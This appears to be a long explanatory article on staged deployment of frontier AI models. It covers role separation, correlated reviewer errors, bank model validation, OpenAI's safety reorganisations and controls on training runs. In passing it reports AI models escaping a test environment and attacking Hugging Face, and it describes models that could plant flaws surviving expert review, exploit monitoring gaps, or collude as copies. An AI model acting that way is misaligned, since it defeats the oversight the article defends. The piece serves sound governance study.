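# Staged AI deployment: separating research, evaluation, audit, approval and production

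## The five roles and the failures their separation is meant to prevent

Staged deployment organises the work between training an AI model and letting the public use it. The model moves through a series of stages, with different people responsible for each. The stages are separated by gates, which the model may not pass until someone has reviewed specified evidence. This matters most at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, because one release can give millions of people access to a new capability at once.

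A company can have a single team train a model, test it, declare it safe and deploy it, and this may be sensible for a small system that can do little harm. The drawback is that the team then has to question its own work.

Staged deployment divides the work into five roles. Research designs and trains the model, and the people doing this work want the model to succeed. Evaluation tests what that particular model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Audit checks whether the organisation's controls, tests and decisions work as it claims. Approval is the recorded decision, by a named person or body, that the model may pass to the next stage and on what conditions. Production covers the systems that serve the model to users and the staff who run them. A role need not be a department. In a company of thirty people, somebody will probably hold two roles, and some combinations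 are more harmful than others.

### One model from training to users

Suppose a company has nearly finished a language model called Heron. The research team began with a computing budget, a body of data and a set of criteria that the finished model would have to meet. It now produces the trained model and a record of how it was developed, including known faults. The team then freezes a release candidate, which is the exact version it proposes for release, together with the prompts and safeguards that will run with it. The team can also decline to put Heron forward, which costs the company less than any later refusal.

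The evaluators receive the release candidate and, ideally, a copy without safeguards, since a safeguard can hide an ability without removing it. Suppose the copy without safeguards gives real help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and the version with safeguards declines in 97 attempts out of 100. The evaluators report this in an evidence package, the set of reports on capabilities, safeguards and residual risk (the risk that remains once the safeguards are working) on which the decision will be based. They do not decide whether three failures in 100 are acceptable. They may refuse to report on a model that research keeps changing, because Monday's results don't describe a newer version swapped in on Thursday. They may also refuse to call a test conclusive if they ran out of time.

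That question falls to the approver, an executive or a committee, who receives the package along with any dissent. The approver produces a short record of which version is approved, for which users, on what conditions and until when. For example, the approver might approve Heron for one per cent of traffic first (a canary release), with a filter for cyberattack requests and a new review after thirty days. The approver may also refuse the release, ask for more tests or go against the evaluators' advice. The record should show any such override and the reasons for it.

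Production receives the approved version and its conditions. It runs the service and produces telemetry, the data that a live system collects automatically, such as logs and filter alerts. Its staff may refuse to serve any version that does not match the one in the record, however senior the person asking. When something goes wrong, they can roll back, returning users to the previous version.

Audit takes place outside this sequence. Some weeks later, the auditors review Heron's file and check whether the evaluators tested the version now in production, whether the approver saw the three failures in a hundred or only a slide describing the safeguards as effective, and whether the filter is on. They report to the board. Auditors usually cannot stop a release, but they can withhold assurance by declining to tell the board that the process works.

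Writers on AI governance use "audit" loosely, so it is easily confused with evaluation. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) lists a "model audit", which examines the model and its training data, beside a "governance audit", which examines the company. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) count outside experts who probe a model for dangerous abilities as external auditors. To keep the roles separate, evaluators should report on the model and auditors on the company that made it. A company can therefore pass an audit and still release a dangerous model, if the evaluators reported the danger correctly and the approver knowingly accepted it. It can also produce a harmless model by luck, through a process that any auditor ought to fail.

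### Segregation of duties and the three lines model

The idea is much older than AI. Accountants call it segregation of duties, and the rule is that no single person should control every step of a transaction. In an ordinary purchase, one employee asks for the goods, a manager approves the order, a clerk checks the delivery against it, and a cashier releases the money. An employee who did all four jobs could place a fake order, record it as delivered and pay a friend. Dividing the jobs among four people means that the same fraud requires collusion, and that several people have a chance to catch an honest mistake. Government bodies are subject to the same rule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, revised its requirements for them in 2025, and its *Federal Internal Control Standards* include segregation of duties among the controls that managers must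 design.

The comparison with AI holds fairly well, except in the skill the checker needs. A clerk can count boxes without knowing how to make their contents, but evaluating a frontier model takes much of the skill needed to train it, and people with that skill tend to work in research.

Large companies organise risk work more broadly through the three lines model. The first line provides the company's products and manages the risks that come with them. The second line lends expertise to the first, monitors it and challenges its judgements. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board, and its task, in Schuett's phrase, is to "supervise the supervisors". *The Three Lines Model* (2020), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), makes the board ultimately accountable for governance. The IIA revised the text in July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on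 the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the revision kept the core structure and said more about accountability, independence and coordination.

Putting the five AI roles into this scheme takes some judgement.

| Role | Counterpart in a purchase | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The employee who wants the goods | First line |
| Evaluation | The clerk who checks the delivery | First line with second-line help, on Schuett's account; second line if evaluators answer to a risk officer |
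| Sign-off | The manager who approves | Senior management that owns the risk, under the board's oversight |
| Production | The cashier who releases the money | First line |
| Audit | The auditor who samples the files afterwards | Third line |

Evaluation is hard to assign to one line. In Schuett's account, the people who build a model are also responsible for estimating its risks, which they do through model evaluations with help from specialists in the risk function. A company could therefore adopt the three lines model in full and still let researchers test their own model. Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it makes decisions and in the second if it only advises. By the same criterion, an evaluation team that reports findings but has no say over the release would belong to the second line, provided that it does not work for the head of research. Other industries have no single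 answer either. Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide from the British auditors' institute, notes that some sectors blend the first two lines, while financial regulators insist on a clear division.

Many organisations use the model, but how much it achieves is uncertain. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88 per cent. Yet Schuett, who reports both surveys, found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. As of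 2023, Schuett saw no sign in public documents that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the model, although the big companies all seemed to have internal auditors. The argument for separation rests more on what has happened where separation was missing or weak than on such studies.

### What goes wrong without it

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers decided not to seek them. The board that investigated the accident examined NASA's organisation as closely as the foam. It found that one programme held authority over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without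 meeting a requirement.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. It alone could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board cited as evidence US Air Force launches, which an independent corporation verifies and which failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. That gap is suggestive at best, since the two sets of launches presumably differed in other ways too.

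The other case is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, but it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees, known as authorised representatives, judge on its behalf whether a design complies. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing for its technical assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA for delegating too much. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The staff took this as evidence that the regulations were at fault.

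Both organisations had some separation. NASA had safety staff, and Boeing's representatives formally acted for the regulator. But the shuttle programme paid for its safety staff and Boeing paid the representatives, so the checkers depended on the people they were checking. Seven mechanisms of failure appear in the two stories, often several at a time, and each has a counterpart in a company about to release a model.

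The most obvious failure is that people judge their own work. One NASA division chief held posts at several levels of the organisation at once, and the board concluded that he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. In Heron's case, the researcher who built the cyberattack filter would also write the attacks that test it and, even in good faith, would tend to write ones that the filter already stops. A reasonable argument for letting builders test their own work is that they understand the system best. Schuett summarises critics of the three lines model, who complain that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line. Separating the roles helps little if the independent evaluator cannot follow what the researchers did.

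A checker who had no part in the work still has a conflict of interest if an honest answer would harm the checker's own interests. In 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These are perceptions, and only of people willing to respond, but a regulator relying on the representatives' candour would want both numbers close to zero.

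Deadline pressure distorts the judgement even of people who have nothing personal to gain. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options after the first flight, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. To save money, it also cut 2,000 hours from the avionics regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Campos and colleagues want the executive who runs the risk process to be separate from the managers who make the risk decisions, because they expect deadlines and performance targets to crowd out safety if nobody challenges those managers. They also want companies to do most of the risk work before the final training run begins, when there is no launch date to defend.

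Another failure is change without review, in which a product changes after reviewers have approved it. In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Such a change is even easier to miss with an AI model. Someone could rewrite Heron's standing instructions or loosen the filter without changing the model itself, and the evidence package would then no longer describe the product in use.

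Some warnings never reach the person who decides. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the result, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, although no rule obliged Boeing to share it. At NASA, the engineers' briefing on the foam strike ran to 40 minutes, but the managers with the power to act heard only about three minutes on the subject. One engineer wrote an email saying that the refusal to get pictures was close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Campos and colleagues describe a general pattern in which people at every level of management have reasons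 to report good news, so a company's leaders may see only a small fraction of the information relevant to their decisions.

Organisations also come to accept deviations gradually. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to strike it. When foam did come off and the shuttle returned safely, engineers concluded that the design could tolerate the damage, and each further safe return seemed to confirm this. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters, and managers gave the event a lower status than they had given similar earlier ones. Columbia flew three months later. The same could happen with AI. If Heron's predecessor missed a safety target by a little, somebody waived the target, and no harm followed, then a slightly larger miss by Heron would look normal. This is the strongest reason not to let the people who need waivers grant them.

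The last mechanism is dividing responsibility among so many people that nobody holds it, and separating roles can contribute to this. Schuett quotes the standard complaint against the three lines model that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". NASA had safety managers in several places but no one in the programme responsible for assembling a picture of the total risk. The FAA's offices communicated poorly with each other about MCAS. At Heron's company, the evaluators may soften a finding because they believe the approver will be cautious, while the approver takes the lack of a loud objection as consent. Adding a reviewer can make this worse and creates another handover where a warning can get lost, so more independence is not the remedy for all seven mechanisms. The usual remedy for this one is to make a single named person responsible for each duty. Campos and colleagues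 call for a risk owner, a senior manager personally responsible for a particular risk, and Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between executives because doing so can dilute it.

### Safety frameworks

AI companies mostly came to these questions instead through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks a company tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published by March 2025. In most of them, the company names a capability that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to test for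 it and to tighten security and strengthen safeguards once a model comes close. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting a deployment. Ten had provisions on accountability, though METR included mere intentions to set up internal or external oversight. Campos and colleagues observed that these policies generally neither build on nor cite the risk-management literature, in which the division of duties is a standard topic. A company can therefore include every element on METR's list in its framework without settling which of the five roles answers to whom.

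## Assigning the roles: reporting lines, incentives and independence

Evaluation is the hardest of the five roles to place. Evaluators need daily access to a model that researchers control, but also enough independence to report that the model isn't ready. A company can put them in its research teams, give them their own department or hire outsiders, but someone will have power over them in each case.

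### Where the evaluators sit

An evaluator who works inside the research team sees Heron months before it becomes a release candidate. She hears informally when a training run behaves oddly, and she can get faults corrected while they are still easy to fix. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for this closeness in July 2026, when the company put its safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. But the head of research then sets the evaluator's pay, decides on her promotion and can move her to other work in a busy month. Even if nobody asks for a favourable result, an evaluator who has held up two launches will think hard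 before holding up a third.

A separate safety department, whose head reports to the chief executive or a risk officer, lets evaluators disagree with the research team without disagreeing with their own boss. The Columbia board wanted something like this for NASA. But the department learns things late and second-hand, has to ask the research team for access to the model, and still belongs to a company that wants to launch.

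Outside evaluators, such as METR or a government institute, don't depend on the company for their careers. Some know things that nobody inside does, such as how people make biological weapons. Yet the company usually decides which version of the model they see, for how long and what they may publish, and two weeks with a model will reveal less than months of daily use. A firm that depends on repeat contracts also has some of the same worries as Boeing's authorised representatives, and the same problem arises in how a company chooses and pays its auditors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes third-party evaluations as additional evidence for checking the company's own test results. That seems sensible, because outsiders are better at catching what internal evaluators overlook than at replacing them.

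A separate evaluation department can still depend on the research department for everything it needs. The company therefore has to decide who controls the evaluators' money and careers and whom they may approach, as well as where they sit on the organisation chart.

The evaluators' budget should cover computing time as well as salaries, since a research head can block a test by withholding computing time without formally refusing the test. Someone outside research should set the amount before any results come in. Even a public promise offers limited protection. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to its Superalignment team when it created the team to work on controlling future AI systems. As Lawfare recounts, the team dissolved almost as soon as its two leaders left.

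Evaluators should get no bonus for a launch, and the head of research shouldn't write their appraisals. Deciding what to reward instead is harder, because an evaluator paid per fault will find many trivial ones. It is probably better to check after six months whether Heron has behaved in use as the evaluator's report predicted, and to base the reward on that.

Evaluators also need a written right to go to the approver, and to at least one board member, without their manager's permission. The NASA engineer who never sent his email might have used such a right. The rule has to specify which information evaluators may share, because disputes arise over this. In October 2026 Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, published a letter to its leadership warning that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI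 replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The public statements don't settle whether OpenAI was right to fire them, but even if it was, their colleagues may become more cautious about raising concerns.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

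Suppose three reviewers examine Heron, and each misses a given serious fault 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the time, or 0.8 per cent. Colleagues rarely err that independently. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with backup equipment that fails together with the equipment it backs up, and one of their tools for it is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a share, β, that comes from a cause common to all the components, and a remainder that strikes each one separately. For *n* reviewers who each miss a fault with probability *p*, the chance that they all miss it is roughly

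β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, the probability that all three miss a fault is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1³ = 0.101. Together they let through about 101 faults in a thousand, compared with eight if they were independent and 200 for one reviewer alone.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two reviewers all miss | Three reviewers all miss | Ten reviewers all miss |
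|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Two reviewers who share a tenth of their misses catch more faults than ten who share half. Independence can also make up for a lack of skill. If an insider misses 10 per cent of faults, adding a second insider who is just as good but shares 80 per cent of those misses lowers the combined miss rate to about 8 per cent. Adding an outsider instead, who misses 30 per cent for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 3 per cent.

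In a release review, the shared cause is often the data. If all three reviewers use the same set of attack prompts and none are in Vietnamese, no reviewer will learn that Heron's filter works badly in that language. They may also all rely on the research team's description of which tools the model can use. If the reviewers share a superior, they may each see a fault but decide not to press the point. If they share a deadline, they all stop testing on Thursday, and a fault that takes two weeks to find stays hidden however many people look. These problems need different remedies, because having reviewers report to different superiors would not fix a gap in the test set, and adding a second test set would not give them more time.

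Separate teams will still make some of the same mistakes, whoever employs them, because certain problems trip up capable people in the same way. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, which students at two universities had written separately from one specification, on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

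A company can roughly estimate its own β by planting known faults. Suppose it hides 50 in a test version of Heron and records which reviewers find each one. If three reviewers each miss ten, and their misses are independent, an average of 0.4 faults will escape all three. If five escape instead, β is about a half. The estimate is crude because planted faults are probably easier to find or stranger than real ones, but most organisations would otherwise have no estimate.

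The formula gives the chance that nobody notices a fault. It leaves out cases where a reviewer notices a fault but can't get anyone to act.

### Evidence from banks

Banks have faced the same choice over the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators thought this required incentives, competence and influence. They also said that validators should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passes.

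That list also works well for AI evaluators, because each usual arrangement tends to fall short on a different item. Embedded evaluators are competent but lack the incentive, and outsiders, who do have it, often can't get anyone to listen. The regulators also wanted supervisors to judge independence by actions and outcomes, not treat it as an end in itself. They let developers do some of the validation as long as an independent party reviewed it critically.

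Research on banks' internal risk models suggests what such arrangements can achieve. The international Basel II rules allowed a bank, with its supervisor's approval, to use its own models to decide how much capital to hold against a loan. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it. The lower the predicted chance of default, the less capital the bank needed. The rules also required the unit in charge of the risk ratings to be functionally independent of the staff who made the loans.

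Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what followed in Germany. Banks moved to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so a single bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older, standard rules. This let the researchers compare similar loans in the same period. For loans under the banks' own models, predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual ones, so a prediction of 2 per cent would have meant an actual rate of 2.5 to 3 per cent. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that some of their staff knew the real risk.

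Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. They used syndicated loans, in which several American banks lend to one borrower and each estimates the risk separately. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same borrower, by as much as a percentage point across a portfolio. The pattern held when the researchers compared each bank with itself at different times, so it doesn't simply reflect some banks having worse modellers.

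Neither study compared strong validators with weak ones, so neither measures how much independent validation helps. But both found that bias persisted in a heavily supervised industry whose rules required separation. A likely reason is that the risk unit was independent of the lending desk, but the whole bank gained from a low estimate. A safety department has the same problem when the whole company gains from a launch. Separating it from research removes one team's incentive but not the company's, which is the best argument for having at least one outside reviewer.

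### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. When she wrote, the newspaper had not withdrawn its report. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original story and said the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness.

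The two sides therefore agree on more than the headlines suggested. Both accept that senior people lead the work by subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, justified the change by promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He also thought that the company's technical advances called for more robust safeguards. According to CTech, OpenAI also described the change as part of streamlining before selling shares to the public.

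Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. This matters if risks combine. Heron might fall just short of the danger thresholds for both cyberattacks and working unsupervised, and each subject leader could truthfully report that all was well. OpenAI's denial partly answers the objection, since Jain receives every report. To answer it fully, somebody under Jain must also have the job of putting the reports together, a job nobody had in the shuttle programme.

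The July reorganisation, which the company doesn't dispute, raises a more serious objection. Safety teams began to report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* points out that Glaese reports to Chen, and quotes Chen's memo to staff: "we are training models at a much faster cadence". If those reporting lines still held in August, the executive responsible for the pace of training also oversaw the people best placed to ask for a slower one, and both groups faced the same deadline.

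Critics' complaint about the timing of the change carries less weight. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and such an incident might well lead a company to reorganise its safety work. The turnover is harder to dismiss. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI had already broken up that team, formed in 2024, and moved its seven members elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of several safety teams. Evaluators who expect a new boss every year have little reason to risk goodwill by fighting the research team.

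On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety, which counts in the company's favour. An executive who runs both research and safety can do that without departments having to negotiate. But the pause followed an embarrassing escape, so it is little evidence of whether an evaluator with a worrying test result could have obtained a pause beforehand.

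### Objections to separation

Separation slows everything down, which is the most common complaint about it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed fault would do. Suppose one release candidate in twenty has a serious fault. A single reviewer who misses 20 per cent of faults lets one through in 1 per cent of releases, and a second, independent reviewer cuts that to 0.2 per cent. The second review is then worthwhile if a missed fault would do more than 125 times as much damage as the delay. If the two reviewers share half their misses, the threshold rises to about 222 times. A model that might help somebody make a pathogen easily meets that standard, but a new tone of voice for a customer-service bot rarely will. This is a reason to grade the reviews by risk, and to start them early, as Campos and colleagues recommend.

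A better argument for integration is that separate evaluators lose touch with the technology. A specialist who left research two years ago may not know how to get the best performance out of a current model, and so may report that it can't do something it can. Moving people between research and evaluation for a year at a time keeps their skills fresh, but an evaluator may then be judging the work of her next boss. The bank regulators' compromise seems better to careful skeptics on both sides. Developers run many of the tests, while evaluators choose some of their own, repeat a sample of the developers' tests and inspect the raw results. To keep up with the technology, the evaluators still need access to both the newest models and the researchers' notes.

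The last complaint is that people take less care when others are also responsible. This can make three reviewers less effective than two. If each of three reviewers relies on the others and so misses 40 per cent of faults, all three miss the same fault 6.4 per cent of the time, even if their errors are independent. On the same assumption, two careful reviewers who each miss 20 per cent both miss a fault only 4 per cent of the time. Researchers can also become less careful once they regard safety as the evaluators' job. It helps if reviewers file their findings before seeing anyone else's, and if the company counts a fault found late against everyone who should have found it earlier, including the builders. Neither measure guarantees care, so a company that can't keep a third reviewer attentive may do better with two.

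### A minimum for a small company

A company of thirty people can't afford a safety department, but rules can provide most of what it needs. For each release, it should name one evaluator who hasn't worked on that model. The evaluator reports on this task to the chief executive, or to a director if the chief executive leads the research. Whoever the evaluator reports to also sets the evaluator's bonus and doesn't tie it to the launch date.

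Two combinations of roles are worth forbidding even at this size. Nobody should approve the release of a model that they built, and nobody should be the only tester of a safeguard that they wrote. Other combinations are tolerable. For example, a research engineer can also run the servers if the deployment software refuses any version that isn't on the approved list and somebody else controls that list.

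Researchers on different projects can evaluate each other's models, which costs almost nothing and keeps their skills up to date. But they have a reason to be lenient, because the colleagues they evaluate will later evaluate them. The company should therefore bring in an outsider to test whichever model ability worries it most, even if only for a week or two. Before the outsider starts, the company should agree in writing that the full report will go to a director as well as to management. It should also set a minimum testing period that starts when research freezes the release candidate, so that a late delivery postpones the launch and doesn't shorten the testing.

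### When AI agents do the work

AI agents increasingly do parts of these jobs. One agent might write Heron's training code, a second might write the tests, a third might grade the answers and a fourth might summarise everything for the approver. If all four run on the same underlying model, their β may be close to 1, even if their instructions assign them different roles. A model helping to test itself is the most obvious case of this problem.

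Buying the checker from another developer only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The models a company would most want as checkers are therefore among the most likely to share errors with the model they check.

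Segregation of duties also relies on collusion being risky, since any participant may reveal it. But copies of one model might make the same bad choice without communicating. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes a middle tier of loss-of-control risk at which a model could insert flaws that "survive expert review" and exploit gaps in monitoring if it had an incentive to. A company that suspects a model has reached that tier has little reason to trust another copy's evaluation of it.

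Agents have some advantages as checkers. They have no pay or promotion at stake, and a company can enforce their separation in software more strictly than it could with people. It can deny the agent that writes training code permission to alter test results, and it can hide from the grading agent which team produced the model. Control over an agent's instructions takes the place of a reporting line. If the head of research can edit the grading agent's prompt, choose which model does the grading, or discard a run and start again, the grader is not independent of research. The evaluation team should own those instructions and keep a record of every run, including the discarded ones. People should also read a random sample of the raw transcripts, because a summary written by another agent may omit the same things that the grader missed.

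## Controlling training and internal use before release

Inside an AI company, the agents that write code and grade tests often run on a model that the company has not yet released. By the time Heron's evaluators receive a release candidate, researchers may have spent weeks using earlier versions to write software, search internal documents and launch experiments. Those versions may have access to the company's source code, its training data and the internet, whereas a customer's copy of Heron can normally reach only what the customer gives it. The earlier versions may also be less safe. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) says that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

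Staff also have a reason to give a good model more freedom. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, but used it "quite broadly" inside the company. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that staff often gave the model more access than they gave its predecessors and checked on it less often. In a passage that appears in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic observed that a more capable model can usefully work with more autonomy, so its users have an incentive to oversee it less closely. Supervision therefore tends to loosen just as mistakes become more serious, so a company needs one gate before a training run starts or continues and another before most staff can use the resulting model.

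### Permission to start or continue a training run

A gate this early makes sense because training involves more than calculation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. Many of these tasks now involve writing and running programs, so the model acts on real computers while it is still learning how to behave. OpenAI's models were running in a test environment, not a customer's account, when they attacked Hugging Face.

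OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

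*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The documentation covers the training methods meant to prevent misbehaviour, the containment of the model and the monitoring. A member of another team then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

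Letting each reviewer veto a decision is stricter than requiring a majority vote, but extra vetoes add little if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. That could plausibly happen at OpenAI, where two of the three named reviewers lead research and the July reorganisation also put the safety teams under a research lead. The dissent report may be more valuable than the vetoes if its writer's career doesn't depend on the same people.

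A safety case for training also has to account for changes in the model during the run, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a finished product. Evidence about Heron from the first week is a poor guide to Heron in the fifth, so the argument has to rest mainly on containment and monitoring. A sensible approval would name the starting version, the tools available to the model, the computing budget and an expiry date. Researchers who wanted to add web access in week three would have to apply again.

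OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The company was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice, so the guidelines are better evidence of what OpenAI thinks it should do than of what it was doing.

### Who can stop a run

Each run needs a named owner, who under the September guidelines is a senior research leader. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that these leaders are to answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and that both should count in their performance appraisals. This gives the owner a reason to care, but the owner also loses the most from stopping, since a pause may waste weeks of expensive computing. Somebody outside the research team therefore also needs the power to stop a run. Either person should be able to do so alone,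 but restarting the run should require the original approvers.

Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was aiming in August to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert was among the most serious, the safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't.

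In November the company described a faster stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that research jobs now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August targets still apply, however, an hour could pass before anyone gives the order. Quicker detection, or a rule that needs no human decision, would then help much more than making the stop a few seconds faster. According to the same article, OpenAI has adopted one such rule, which automatically stops a training job if the monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

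Stopping a run doesn't undo what the model has already contributed elsewhere. Heron may have graded answers or written training data for its successor, and any bad behavior could pass to the successor that way. 凤凰网 reports that the guidelines therefore call for a training process that lets staff trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. This requires keeping records from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

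### Separate environments and credentials

Research and production should run on separate systems, and staff should need different credentials (passwords and digital keys) to enter each. A researcher then can't release an unfinished model to customers, and a model that misbehaves in training can't reach customers' data. Agents also need their own credentials. If an agent uses an engineer's account, it can do whatever the engineer can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them took an action. An agent that Heron runs should receive only the permissions it needs for its current task and lose them when the task ends.

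OpenAI's August requirements followed this logic. The company put stronger barriers around any job that runs model-written code and designed its networks so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet. It also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions people hold even when they don't need them. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI was training models in environments with no internet connection. For unreleased models, OpenAI also lists logging, rate limits on access and approval by more than one person among its protections.

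Separation usually weakens through exceptions. Someone on call is given access to both systems for a weekend and still has it a year later, or two teams share a storage service because it's cheaper. A company can look for these exceptions by making a weekly list of every account and service that works in both systems. The list should be very short, and each entry should have an owner and an end date.

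These controls are expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covered. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments.

### The check before wide internal use

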